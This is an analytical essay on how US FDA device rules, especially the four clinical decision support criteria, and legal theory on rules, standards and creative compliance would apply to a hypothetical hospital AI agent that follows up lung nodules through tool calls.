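# Should oversight of AI agents depend on what they compute or what they influence?

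## The question and the kind of agent it concerns

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, usually with a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) at its centre. Many of those steps are calls to other programs. Laws that regulate software first define the software they cover, often by what a program takes in or how it works inside. An agent that leaves the specialised work to other programs can fall outside such a definition and still shape a decision or carry one out. Lawmakers could instead define coverage by how a system's output affects decisions. US medicine is a good place to compare the two approaches because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, already applies a test with elements of both.

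### A hospital agent in four versions

Suppose a patient has had a chest CT scan and a hospital has assigned an agent to follow it up. The agent fetches the scan from the image archive and sends it to a nodule detector, a program that marks small spots in the lung that might be cancer. The FDA has cleared the detector, meaning it has reviewed the program and allowed its sale. The detector marks one nodule, 9 mm across, in the upper right lung. The agent then takes the patient's age, sex and smoking history from the medical record and enters them, with the nodule's features, into a published risk calculator. The calculator returns an 8% chance of cancer.

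Up to this point the agent always does the same thing. Its four versions differ in what happens next:

- Version A forwards the detector's result to the doctor and adds nothing.
- Version B gives the doctor a list of options: a repeat CT in three months, a PET scan, a biopsy, a referral to a lung specialist.
- Version C names one next step, the repeat CT in three months.
- Version D places the order for the repeat CT itself.

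The agent does not examine the image or work out the risk in any of these cases. The analysis stays the same from A to D, while the doctor's part in the decision shrinks.

The agent is hypothetical, but its parts exist. One widely used calculator is the Brock model, a formula that McWilliams and colleagues published in 2013 after studying 7,008 nodules in 2,537 people. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) explains that the model's risk estimate is higher for women, for larger nodules and for nodules in the upper lung. Under the protocol of one international screening trial, a patient with a score of 6% or above gets another CT after three months, while a patient with a lower score waits a year or two. So a doctor who knows the protocol can infer a next step from a score of 8% alone, which makes giving information closer to giving advice than it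 appears in the four versions.

### How an orchestrating agent works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats the loop until it reaches the goal or exhausts a budget. A tool is any program the agent can call along the way, such as an image analyser, a calculator or an ordering system. Orchestration is the work of choosing tools, calling them and combining what they return. An orchestrating agent does that work and leaves the specialised analysis to the tools. The hospital agent goes through the loop like this:

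| Step | Who does the work | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The hospital or the doctor | "Follow up this chest CT" |
| Plan | The agent | Find the scan, check it for nodules, estimate the risk, deal with the result |
| Tool call | The agent writes the request | It sends the scan to the nodule detector |
| Result | The tool | The detector returns the nodule's size and position |
| Next call | The agent | It picks out the values the calculator needs and sends them |
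| Output or action | The agent, plus the ordering system in version D | A forwarded result, a list, a single step or an order |

The agent may have to change its plan after the first result. If the detector finds nothing, there is no nodule to enter into the calculator, and the agent has to decide whether to stop, look for an earlier scan or ask the doctor. Making such decisions is what separates an agent from a script. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, uses "workflow" for systems that run language models and tools along a fixed path, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process and its use of tools. A hospital could build something very like version D as a workflow that always runs the detector and the calculator, and orders a CT whenever the score reaches 6%. The patient would get the same scan, but a rule written only for "agents" would not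 cover the workflow.

Definitions of an agent also differ in how much they require. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only those that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own in pursuit of a high-level goal and can use tools to make substantial changes to their environment. The hospital agent easily meets the first condition, but only version D clearly meets the second, since A, B and C fetch data and report to a person. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, uses a broader definition. It includes any goal-directed medical system that performs a task in several steps and has at least one agentic mechanism, such as planning or the use of external tools. All four versions would qualify.

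When the tools do the analysis, the agent still chooses the tool, selects the inputs, sets the order of the calls, interprets the results and decides what to pass on. It can get any of these steps wrong even when every tool works perfectly. For example, it might pick a calculator developed on a different kind of patient, enter the size of the wrong nodule, or leave a second finding out of its summary.

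The choice of tool alone can matter a great deal. *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (Qu, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the real system most similar to the hospital agent, a research system from Vanderbilt University. It compares a new patient's scan and record with those of earlier patients, finds the group the patient most resembles, and prompts a small language model to name one of eight lung cancer risk models, including the Brock model, which it then runs. The team built it because no single model does best everywhere, and their results show how much performance can vary. They scored each model by how well it ranked patients with cancer above patients without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among patients from Vanderbilt's lung screening programme, a model called DeepLungIPN scored 0.510 and another called DeepLungScreening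 scored 0.811. In a second Vanderbilt group, DeepLungIPN scored 0.824 and DeepLungScreening scored 0.545. A program that only picked between these two models would not calculate any risk itself, but its pick would determine whether the doctor received a useful estimate or one little better than guessing.

The same system shows that the border between agent and tool depends partly on what one counts as the agent. Before the language model makes its choice, an image-processing pipeline extracts features from the CT scan, and the search for similar patients uses them. Whether the agent analyses images depends on whether one counts the pipeline as part of it or as a tool.

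In other cases it is easier to separate the model's work from that of its tools. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, a set of cancer tools and 20 simulated patients. For one patient, GPT-4 used MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, on two scans from different dates. It then passed the resulting values to a calculator, which calculated that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. The tools did the outlining and the arithmetic, but GPT-4 chose to compare the two scans, and the conclusion about the patient depended on that choice. Across all the cases, the tasks required 64 tool calls. GPT-4 made 56 of them, all successfully, and did not attempt the other eight.

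Fan and colleagues found that research on medical agents still relies mostly on public benchmarks, simulations and old patient data. It is therefore a better guide to what such agents can do than to what hospitals let them do, and none of the above is evidence about hospitals' daily practice.

### What a scope definition decides

A scope definition is the part of a rule that specifies which systems the rule covers. It usually gets less attention than the duties that depend on it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, explains that when software counts as a medical device, its maker must register with the FDA, list the product, run a quality system, and report adverse events. Most AI-enabled devices so far have also needed FDA review before sale. These requirements apply only to software functions that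 meet the legal definition of a device, because the FDA has no authority over other software functions.

The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* treats each function of a product separately. When a product combines device functions with functions that Congress has excluded, the government "shall not regulate" the excluded ones as devices. The FDA may still assess how an excluded function affects the product's device functions.

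In the hospital example, the nodule detector is a device in all four versions, and its maker owes the full set of duties. If the agent is not a device, device law does not require anyone to test whether it picks the right calculator, or to report it when it orders a scan for the wrong patient. Stricter duties on device makers would not change that. A scope definition can also be too broad. One that covered every program that handles medical records would put a device maker's duties on software that only moves files. Other laws still apply when a system falls outside one rule. For example, the doctor owes the patient a duty of care whatever the agent's status.

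Writers on agents have begun to describe the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that device regimes cover the model but "reach the action only where the device is itself the actor". In version D, the detector is the device, but the agent takes the action. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes the FDA's software framework for being designed for static algorithms with well-defined inputs and outputs. The paper leaves open whether each agent in a network of hospital agents would need its own clearance or the FDA could evaluate the network as one system.

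### Method, influence and intended use

A method test defines the scope of oversight by what a system takes in, how it works internally or how its maker built it. Examples are "software that analyses medical images" and "any model trained with more than a given amount of computing power". An influence test defines the scope by what a system's output does to a decision or to the world, as in "software that directs a doctor's choice of treatment" or "software that places medical orders".

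All four versions take in the same data and make the same calls, so a method test has to treat them alike. It may cover all of them or none, depending on its wording (does fetching a scan count as acquiring an image?). An influence test can distinguish between them, but it has to specify how much influence is enough. That line could fall between A and B, between B and C, or between C and D, and it may not be sharp. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper acknowledges that outputs may fall along a continuum from non-directive to action-directing.

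A third basis for scope is intended use, the purpose a maker gives a product. FDA's *Step 1*, part of the agency's online guide for software developers, defines it as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include what they say about the product, how they designed it, and how they distribute it, so a disclaimer does not necessarily settle what the intended use is. Two identical programs can have different intended uses if one maker sells its program as an office assistant and the other sells it for following up lung scans. A program can also have a large influence that nobody intended, as when a hospital connects the office assistant to its ordering system.

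US medical device law starts from intended use. Roughly, an instrument, machine or similar article, including a component or accessory, is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including clinical decision support (CDS) software that meets four criteria. CDS software gives clinicians information or advice for a medical decision.

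The criteria are a useful case because they mix the two tests. The first two are method tests. One of them keeps software within the device definition if its purpose includes processing or analysing a medical image, and FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes both as being about types of data inputs. The other two are influence tests. They concern whether the software supports a clinician's judgement or directs it, and whether the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. The statute phrases these, like the rest of the exclusion, in terms of the software's purpose, not what it turns out to do.

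### The main positions

One position is to keep method tests, because a developer can establish what a program takes in before selling it, and lawmakers can add to the list of inputs or techniques if the present wording misses some agents. Another is to replace them with influence tests, which cover an agent based on its effect on the decision. An agent like version D would then fall under the rule regardless of what it computes.

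A rule can also combine the two tests, and its scope then depends on whether software must meet one or both. A rule that covers software if it analyses images *or* directs a decision covers more than either test alone. A rule that requires both covers less, and would exclude an agent that directs decisions using other programs' analysis. The FDA's test is of the wider kind, because CDS software that fails any one of the exclusion criteria stays within the device definition.

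Stakeholders also disagree about the FDA's legal powers. The Congressional Research Service reports that some think the current device authorities fit AI poorly and want new ones, while others find them flexible enough. Some have suggested a framework for generative AI that would treat it less like a device and more like a health care provider. The FDA has limited room to choose among these positions because the four criteria are in the statute. The agency can reinterpret them or decline to enforce them in some cases, but only Congress can replace them.

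## Arguments from legal theory for each kind of test

Legal scholars were arguing about how to word laws long before AI agents existed. We can use their arguments to predict how hard method tests and influence tests are to apply, what each one misses, and how easily a maker can get around it. We can then check those predictions against evidence.

### Form and function, rule and standard

People often confuse two distinctions. The first is between formal classifications, which sort things by stated features, and functional classifications, which sort them by the role they play. Method tests are formal and influence tests are functional. The second is between rules, which fix the answer in advance, and standards, which leave it open until someone judges a particular case. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

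It is natural to expect method tests to be rules and influence tests to be standards. But all four combinations are possible, as these invented examples show:

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Method test** | Covers software that computes measurements from the pixels of a CT scan | Covers software that uses sophisticated analytical techniques |
| **Influence test** | Covers software that places a medical order without a clinician's confirmation | Covers software that substantially shapes a clinician's decision |

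The hospital agent leaves all the measuring to its nodule detector, so the rule about pixels covers none of versions A to D. Nobody could say with confidence whether "sophisticated analytical techniques" includes any of them. The rule about unconfirmed orders covers only version D, assuming the agent orders the CT without asking, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. The standard about shaping decisions surely covers D, probably covers C, which names one next step, and may cover B, which lists options. So if an influence test proves unpredictable in practice, the main cause may be its open wording rather than its focus on influence.

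The term "precise rule" combines two properties that *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates: how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, and when it gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Either can be crude or finely detailed.

### What it costs to decide in advance

The economic case for rules comes from an earlier article, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which compared the costs of the two. Lawmakers who write a rule have to work out the right answer before anyone acts, but they do it only once. Lawmakers who write a standard leave most of that work to everyone who later applies the law, including makers, their lawyers, officials and courts. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how many cases will arise.

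Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per case. For *n* cases the totals are:

- rule: 1,000,000 + 10*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 1,000*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when 900,000 = 990*n*, or at about 909 cases. With 100 cases, the rule costs $1,001,000 and the standard $200,000. With 5,000 cases, the rule costs $1,050,000 and the standard $5,100,000.

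Whether a rule is worth writing for AI agents depends largely on what counts as a case. If each product needs only one decision about its status, there may be too few cases to justify a rule. If someone has to decide again whenever a hospital connects a new tool or the maker changes the language model, there will soon be many more cases, and a rule looks better. But such rapid change can also make a rule obsolete. If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule at full cost from time to time, while the standard can stay as it is, each new version of the rule has to last for about 1,010 cases to pay for itself (1,000,000 divided by 990).

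Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A standard gives them less guidance because its content is settled only after they act. The maker of version C can tell at once that a rule about unconfirmed orders does not apply, but has to pay for legal advice, which may be wrong, to find out whether version C "substantially shapes" decisions.

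These arguments support precise wording where there are many similar cases, but that is not a reason to prefer method tests, because the rule about unconfirmed orders is just as precise as the rule about pixels.

### Covering too much and too little

A test that is easy to apply is of little use if it gives the wrong answers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) uses two standard terms for the errors a definition can make. A definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be included.

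Both the computation test and the influence test can cover too much or too little. A rule for "software that processes medical images" would cover the archive that stores the hospital's scans, while a rule for software that measures nodules would miss an agent that orders the wrong scan after another program has measured the nodules. An influence test that covered any software affecting a medical decision would include the hospital's appointment calendar. Schuett makes the same objection to definitions of AI that refer to outputs "influencing" an environment, because they include game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. An influence test limited to software that decides with no human involved would miss version C, even in a hospital where doctors approve everything it proposes.

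Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that even thoughtful definitions of robots and AI risk quickly becoming overbroad, underinclusive or irrelevant. One of their examples, which also appears in Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), is US computer-crime law, whose definition of protected computers came to include refrigerators. Definitions can also become too narrow. According to Stanford Law School's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI*, a definition of AI fixed a decade earlier would probably have missed neural networks, the technique behind today's language models.

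### Following the letter of a rule

The errors described so far are accidents of drafting. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied what happens when companies look for such errors deliberately. McBarnet calls this "creative compliance", which UNSW's *Deferred Prosecutions* describes as technical compliance that departs from the rationale behind a legal requirement.

*Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet 2010) draws on some 25 years of interviews with lawyers, bankers, accountants and regulators. One case concerns the 1988 Basel agreement, which set how much capital banks must hold against their risks. The safest grade, tier 1, consisted mainly of shareholders' equity, because a bank never has to repay it. By 1989, issuers could claim tier 1 status for preference shares that were "permanent" in legal form but that they could in practice redeem after five years. These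 shares met the rule while providing less permanent capital than it was meant to require.

The maker of an image-reading product could similarly move the image analysis into a separately sold detector and keep every choice about the patient in the agent. The agent would then fall outside a rule about image analysis, although the patient's care would be the same. McBarnet's interviewees knew they were getting around regulation, but an agent's maker may have no such intention, because engineers normally build agents by splitting work between tools. A clause against deliberate evasion would not help much when the gap is unintentional.

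Precise influence tests have a similar weakness. If a rule covers software that names a single next step, the maker of version C can add a second option that no sensible doctor would choose. If it covers unconfirmed orders, the maker of version D can add a confirmation box that doctors click without reading. McBarnet describes a close parallel from accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, new US accounting rules required a company to put certain legally separate entities on its own books if it held a majority of their "variable interests", a measure meant to capture economic substance by tracking who really bore the risks and benefits. Analysts at the bank Nomura wrote that the "holy grail" would be to disperse the variable interests without dispersing the risks and benefits.

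McBarnet concludes that creative compliance "thrives on rule based regulation". Broad principles should be harder to get around, and Black's *Principles Based Regulation* lists less creative compliance among their claimed benefits. But a principle can go unused. UK company law required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and the chairman of the standard-setting board wanted that requirement to override technical compliance. McBarnet and Whelan studied the panel that enforced UK accounting standards in the 1990s and found no instance of it using the requirement to reject accounts that followed the specific rules. McBarnet adds that regulators hesitate to enforce principles because critics call such decisions subjective and retrospective, and that lawyers can work on the wording of principles too. However, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) points out that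 detailed rules do not necessarily avoid many of the problems with principles.

An open influence standard should therefore be harder to evade than a precise method rule, provided someone enforces it. A maker can escape a method test by rearranging the software without changing its effects, but can escape a well-enforced influence standard only by reducing the influence, which is presumably the law's purpose. This comparison does not separate the advantage of looking at influence from the advantage of open wording.

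### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett proposes a fuller checklist of six requirements, derived from EU and US legal principles and good legislative practice. He scores three ways of defining scope against them: by technical approach (how developers built the system), by application (what people use it for) and by capability (what it can do).

| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
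|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise: one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable, in principle, without expert knowledge | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable: deciding takes little effort and uses information people typically have | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible enough to accommodate technical progress | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

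Schuett assigned the scores and calls them subjective, but they are a useful starting point. Definitions by technical approach, which are method tests, score well on every criterion for how easy a law is to apply, but badly on whether it covers the right things. Schuett argues that no single technique accounts for the relevant risks, while a long list of techniques would cover too much. None of the three approaches avoids under-inclusion.

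The scores are harder to carry over to influence tests. Capability is the closest of the three, and one of Schuett's examples is the ability to make decisions without human involvement, which describes version D well. But capability is what a system can do, whereas influence is how its output affects somebody's decision. An inspector can check whether the agent is able to place orders by looking at its connections to the hospital's systems. To check whether version C's suggestion determines what doctors do, the inspector has to watch doctors. The good scores for precision and practicability therefore carry over to influence tests about actions, but much less to those about advice.

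Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a law for facial recognition systems used by police and trained with a particular method. Requiring all the elements reduces over-inclusion, but it also exempts any system that lacks one of them. A law that required both image analysis and influence over a decision, for example, would not cover the hospital agent.

### Regulating verbs, and technology neutrality

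Casey and Lemley doubt that there is a right definition of "robot". They advise lawmakers to regulate behaviour instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns", whenever possible. Where a law must distinguish robots from other things, they want this decided case by case under six functional criteria, and they think courts are generally better placed than legislators to do it. If there must be a definition, they want regulators to write it and keep it short-lived.

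Their examples show the problems with relying on nouns. They warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person might count as one because of the phone in their pocket. US vehicle safety standards, by contrast, are based on the assumption that only humans drive. In the hospital, a law about ordering scans would apply equally to version D and to a fixed workflow that orders the same scans.

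Verbs do not settle the choice between the two tests, because a rule for software that "analyses" images is still a method test. The advice to use verbs helps with agents only if the law picks verbs that describe effects on the decision, such as "order", "recommend" or "withhold". Schuett also replies to the preference for courts, arguing that judges would have to meet the same requirements as legislators, so leaving the problem of definition to them changes only "the actor who has to solve it". Relying on courts also creates a practical difficulty for medical software, because a court usually rules after something has gone wrong, while a maker has to know before the first sale whether the software needs FDA clearance.

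The advice about verbs reflects an older idea, technology neutrality, which holds that law should apply to conduct or effects in the same way whatever technology produces them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes a strong case for general law over technology-specific law. Dickinson argues that new inventions, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting rules are brittle and protect established companies. Legislators cannot gather the detailed, local knowledge that good technology-specific rules would need. The rules are also hard to update, because formal rulemaking is so slow and legally risky that agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, as courts develop it case by case.

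These arguments count against method tests, which are usually technology-specific. They do not support influence tests, because Dickinson usually prefers not to create a new scheme for a new technology. That preference is a poor fit for a field that already requires approval before sale. If the hospital agent used the wrong calculator and a cancer went untreated, the patient could sue, but would first have to discover which calculator it used. Device review is meant to catch such errors before anyone is hurt.

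Neutral wording also has problems. Schuett notes that a broader definition of a technique is more flexible but less precise, and the same trade-off applies to neutral laws. Neutral wording can also conceal an assumption about technology. A standard written for "drivers" can assume a human at the wheel without mentioning robots. Similarly, a rule that exempts software because a clinician can review its reasoning may assume one program with one chain of reasoning, but an agent's conclusion may depend on several tools from different makers. Sometimes the technology also changes the risk, because a doctor who habitually makes a mistake affects that doctor's patients, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake repeats it in every hospital that installs it.

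### The best case for each test

A developer can apply a method test before release by comparing the definition with documents describing the software's inputs and algorithms, without recruiting doctors or patients. A regulator can check the result from the same documents, and investors and hospitals can plan around it. This certainty also protects makers from officials. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, argues that the language of rules sometimes can and should restrict the people who apply them. A maker whose product analyses no images would then know that the FDA cannot apply an image-analysis rule to it just because the agency has become worried about the product.

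The most serious objection is that an agent has no fixed method. Its maker may sell it without tools and let each hospital connect its own. Whether the agent takes in or analyses images then depends on what the hospital connects, so the maker cannot complete the check before release. Being able to do so was the test's main advantage. One response is to count the agent and all its tools as a single system. That would restore coverage, but it would also make the agent's maker responsible for tools it had never seen, and would again cover software that only passes files along.

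An influence test is attractive because an agent's errors harm patients mainly through what somebody does next. It would also still cover version D if the maker replaced the separate detector with a language model that reads scans itself, because the agent would still place the order. Under a method test, that change might alter the agent's classification. With an influence test, lawmakers would not have to rewrite the definition for each generation of technology, which matters a great deal if rewriting is as costly as Kaplow supposes.

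Influence depends on the user as well as the software. The same suggestion from version C might settle the matter for a tired junior doctor at night and make no difference to a lung specialist the next morning. The maker can't determine this from the code and can only predict it before release, with a strong incentive to predict that doctors will think for themselves. People who judge whether they are serving a law's purpose can judge themselves generously. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2023) describes people who broke the UK's Covid lockdown rules and justified it by appealing to the spirit of the law. Lawmakers could leave less room for such judgements by naming observable signs of influence, such as placing an order or offering only one option. But each sign makes the test easier to design around as well as easier to check, so a very precise influence test has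 much the same weakness as a method test.

An agent's influence over a decision can also differ from the harm it could cause. An agent that books every follow-up appointment has complete control over a decision that is usually harmless. Version A only forwards a result, but if it forwards another patient's result, the doctor may miss a cancer. An influence test therefore also needs to account for what is at stake, or it will measure control instead of harm.

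### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to five predictions, each of which could turn out to be wrong:

1. **Method tests will be cheap to apply.** Makers and regulators should seldom disagree about whether a product is covered. Frequent disputes over what counts as "analysing" an image would count against this.
2. **Method tests will be easy to design around.** Products should gather just outside the line, and some makers should split products to get there. If makers rarely do so even when it would save them a costly review, the worry is overstated.
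3. **Influence tests will follow harm more closely.** The systems they cover should be the ones whose errors change what happens to people, and redesigning a system should not remove it from coverage.
4. **Influence tests will be hard to verify and open to self-serving assessment.** Where makers or users judge their own systems, few should report a large influence, and regulators should have trouble proving otherwise.
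5. **Precise influence tests will behave partly like method tests.** They should be cheaper to apply than open standards, and people should respond by changing the feature that the law names, such as a confirmation step.

Legal theory gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The result of Kaplow's comparison, for example, depends heavily on the figures. If applying the standard cost $100 per case instead of $1,000, the break-even point would move from about 909 cases to 10,000. Theory cannot supply the real costs, or establish how many makers would redesign a product to avoid review or how often a doctor given version C's suggestion would simply follow it.

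## What the FDA's four criteria say about an agent that only calls tools

The hospital agent could fail the two method tests among the FDA's four criteria in several ways, even though it leaves the analysis of the scan to its nodule detector. The influence tests do distinguish between the four versions of the agent, although a list of options does better on them than a risk score alone.

### An exclusion from a wider definition

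A program's maker first has to ask whether the program's function meets the general definition of a device. If it does, the maker then asks whether one of the 2016 exclusions applies. The U.S. Code lists five exclusions: administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of data, and CDS. The four criteria apply only to the CDS exclusion.

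A function that fails one of the criteria loses the CDS exclusion, but it is a device only if it also meets the general definition. The FDA's example is software that analyses images of people's retinas to control access to a building. Analysing these images for a medical purpose would rule out the exclusion, but identifying people is not a medical purpose, so the software is not a device.

The statute does not number the criteria. It describes software with three purposes and withholds the exclusion from any function whose purpose includes handling certain kinds of data. The FDA arranged this into four criteria in its guidance, which it reissued on 29 January 2026:

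| Criterion | What the maker must intend | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | Method |
| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines | Method |
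| 3 | It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition | Influence |
| 4 | It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient | Influence |

The guidance is the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of the statute, so makers can take any other approach that satisfies the statute. This matters because the statute alone leaves several questions about the hospital agent open.

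### Images, patterns and medical information

The FDA defines medical images broadly, to include pictures from CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI machines and other pictures taken for a medical purpose, such as photographs of skin. The definition also includes pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. For example, a holiday photo becomes a medical image when a program checks it for a suspicious mole.

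A signal is a measurement that typically needs special equipment to capture, such as the electrical activity that electrocardiogram (ECG) leads pick up from the heart. A pattern consists of multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns, and its examples cover only a few points on it. Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings are a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record, but a patient's average daily step count is not. An agent's maker therefore can't assume that everything in a medical record counts as medical information.

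The FDA uses a single test to explain "acquire, process, or analyze". Software fails criterion 1 if it assesses or interprets the clinical implications or relevance of an image, signal or pattern. The FDA's examples include taking measurements and "determining size/shape/location of a suspected nodule", which is what the hospital's nodule detector does.

Medical information is the kind of information that clinicians may discuss with each other or with a patient when deciding on care. Well-understood and accepted sources must support its relevance. The FDA's examples include a radiologist's report, a laboratory result, a blood pressure reading, and a summary of the output of legally marketed computer-aided detection (CAD) software, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present".

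### How a tool changes the status of the data

This last example shows the main difficulty with agents. Suppose one company sells a program that reads a CT scan, measures the nodule and gives the doctor a list of follow-up options. The program analyses a medical image, so it fails criterion 1 and is a device. A second company sells version B of the hospital agent, which calls a separate, FDA-cleared detector, gets back the text "one nodule, 9 mm, right upper lung", and gives the doctor the same list. The agent would also be a device if it analysed the scan itself. Because it receives the detector's text instead, it appears to have worked only with medical information, and that input does not make it a device.

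This makes sense because the FDA has already reviewed the detector, and it would be strange if every program that later used the number 9 counted as an image analyser. If a maker splits the product, the image analysis is still subject to oversight, but the agent's own work between the detector and the doctor may not be.

However, a device's output does not always count as medical information. Software that looks for abnormal rhythms in an ECG waveform fails criterion 1 even when the waveform comes from an FDA-cleared device. So does software that recommends drugs based on a file of genetic variants, although a sequencing machine's software has already processed the raw data. In both cases the output is a pattern that somebody has to interpret. If the detector returns text, the agent can treat the text as a finding. "9 mm" is more specific than a count of annotations, but it is a single measurement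 from a legally marketed device, much like a blood pressure reading. If the detector instead returns the scan with a circle drawn on it, and the agent's language model looks at the picture to find the circle, the agent is analysing a medical image.

It is less certain whether an agent meets criterion 1 if it compares scans over time, such as this year's 9 mm nodule with last year's 6 mm one. The FDA lists CT scanners among its examples of signal acquisition systems, and repeated measurements from such a system can form a pattern, so the agent might fail. The FDA counts a series of blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours as a pattern, but says that occasional measurements at separate points in time generally do not form one by themselves. Two scans a year apart look much more like occasional measurements, but the guidance has no example that settles the question.

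### Does fetching a scan "acquire" it?

The hospital agent acquires an image, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it fetches the scan from the archive to send to the detector. The FDA also writes that when an image or other data of the listed types "is used as an input, then the software function remains a device". On a broad reading, every version of the agent fails criterion 1 before the detector runs.

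A narrower reading of "acquire" seems more likely. The only product in the FDA's examples that "acquires" anything is software that takes electrical signals from ECG leads, which suggests the word means capturing data from a patient's body, not copying a file. Congress also excluded software that transfers device data in a separate provision, so it would be odd if moving a scan were enough to disqualify another program from exclusion. That argument isn't conclusive, because the two exclusions are independent and Congress may have wanted to exempt programs that only move images while still regulating programs that move them and then give advice.

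A maker can avoid the problem by having the agent send the detector the scan's reference number, so that the detector fetches the file itself. With this small change, the agent never holds the image, and the patient's care stays the same. Critics of method tests expect this kind of redesign.

### When an agent reads a result meant for a radiologist

The FDA places a stricter limit on the use of other devices' results. These generally count as medical information when their use is consistent with the device's FDA-required labelling, meaning the uses the agency has approved, cleared or authorised. In one FDA example, software uses the result of a genetic test to match lung cancer patients to drugs, and the patients have the same condition for which the test's maker validated it.

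Suppose the FDA cleared the nodule detector to assist radiologists, who examine the scan themselves and use the detector's marks as a check. In the hospital agent's workflow, no radiologist looks at the marks before the agent enters the nodule's size into the calculator. This gives the detector a different user and a more important role than its clearance describes. On a strict reading, the detector's result is no longer medical information, so the agent fails criterion 2. Even version B, which only lists options, would fail.

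The agent's maker could reply that the FDA says "generally", so a result used in another way might still be medical information. If the detector's labelling specifies the patients and scanners in detail but is vague about who reads the result, the maker could point to that too. It could also instruct hospitals to have a radiologist confirm each mark first. If a hospital skipped that step, the maker could argue that it had intended only the permitted use, although the FDA can look at a product's design as well as its instructions.

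The safest design waits for the radiologist's report, which is on the FDA's list of medical information. But waiting takes time that a hospital may have bought the agent to save. The labelling condition is probably the most important limit on splitting a product into an agent and its tools. It is also an unusual method test, because the answer depends on another company's documents, so a maker could not find it by examining its own software.

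### When influence alone makes software a device

The influence criteria can bring software under oversight even when its inputs raise no concern. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's reported findings and other information about a patient with a suspected stroke to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The software does not process images itself, but the FDA considers it a device function because it fails criteria 3 and 4. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example satisfies any criterion not mentioned as failed, so this software satisfies criteria 1 and 2.

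In a less urgent example, the software uses a patient's age and sex and a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures to list follow-up options, such as regular bone scans or a referral to a specialist. The FDA accepts this as non-device software if it also meets criterion 4. The stroke program also works from a radiologist's words, but it gives a specific answer in an emergency rather than a list the doctor has time to consider.

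Under the FDA's reading of criterion 3, software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, as long as its maker does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A list of options meets this criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive does not. Criterion 4 excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it considers worse when people must act urgently.

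### One clinically appropriate recommendation

A strict ban on single answers would be awkward when only one option is clinically appropriate. Since January 2026, the FDA has therefore exercised enforcement discretion in such cases. If the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it, although those requirements still apply.

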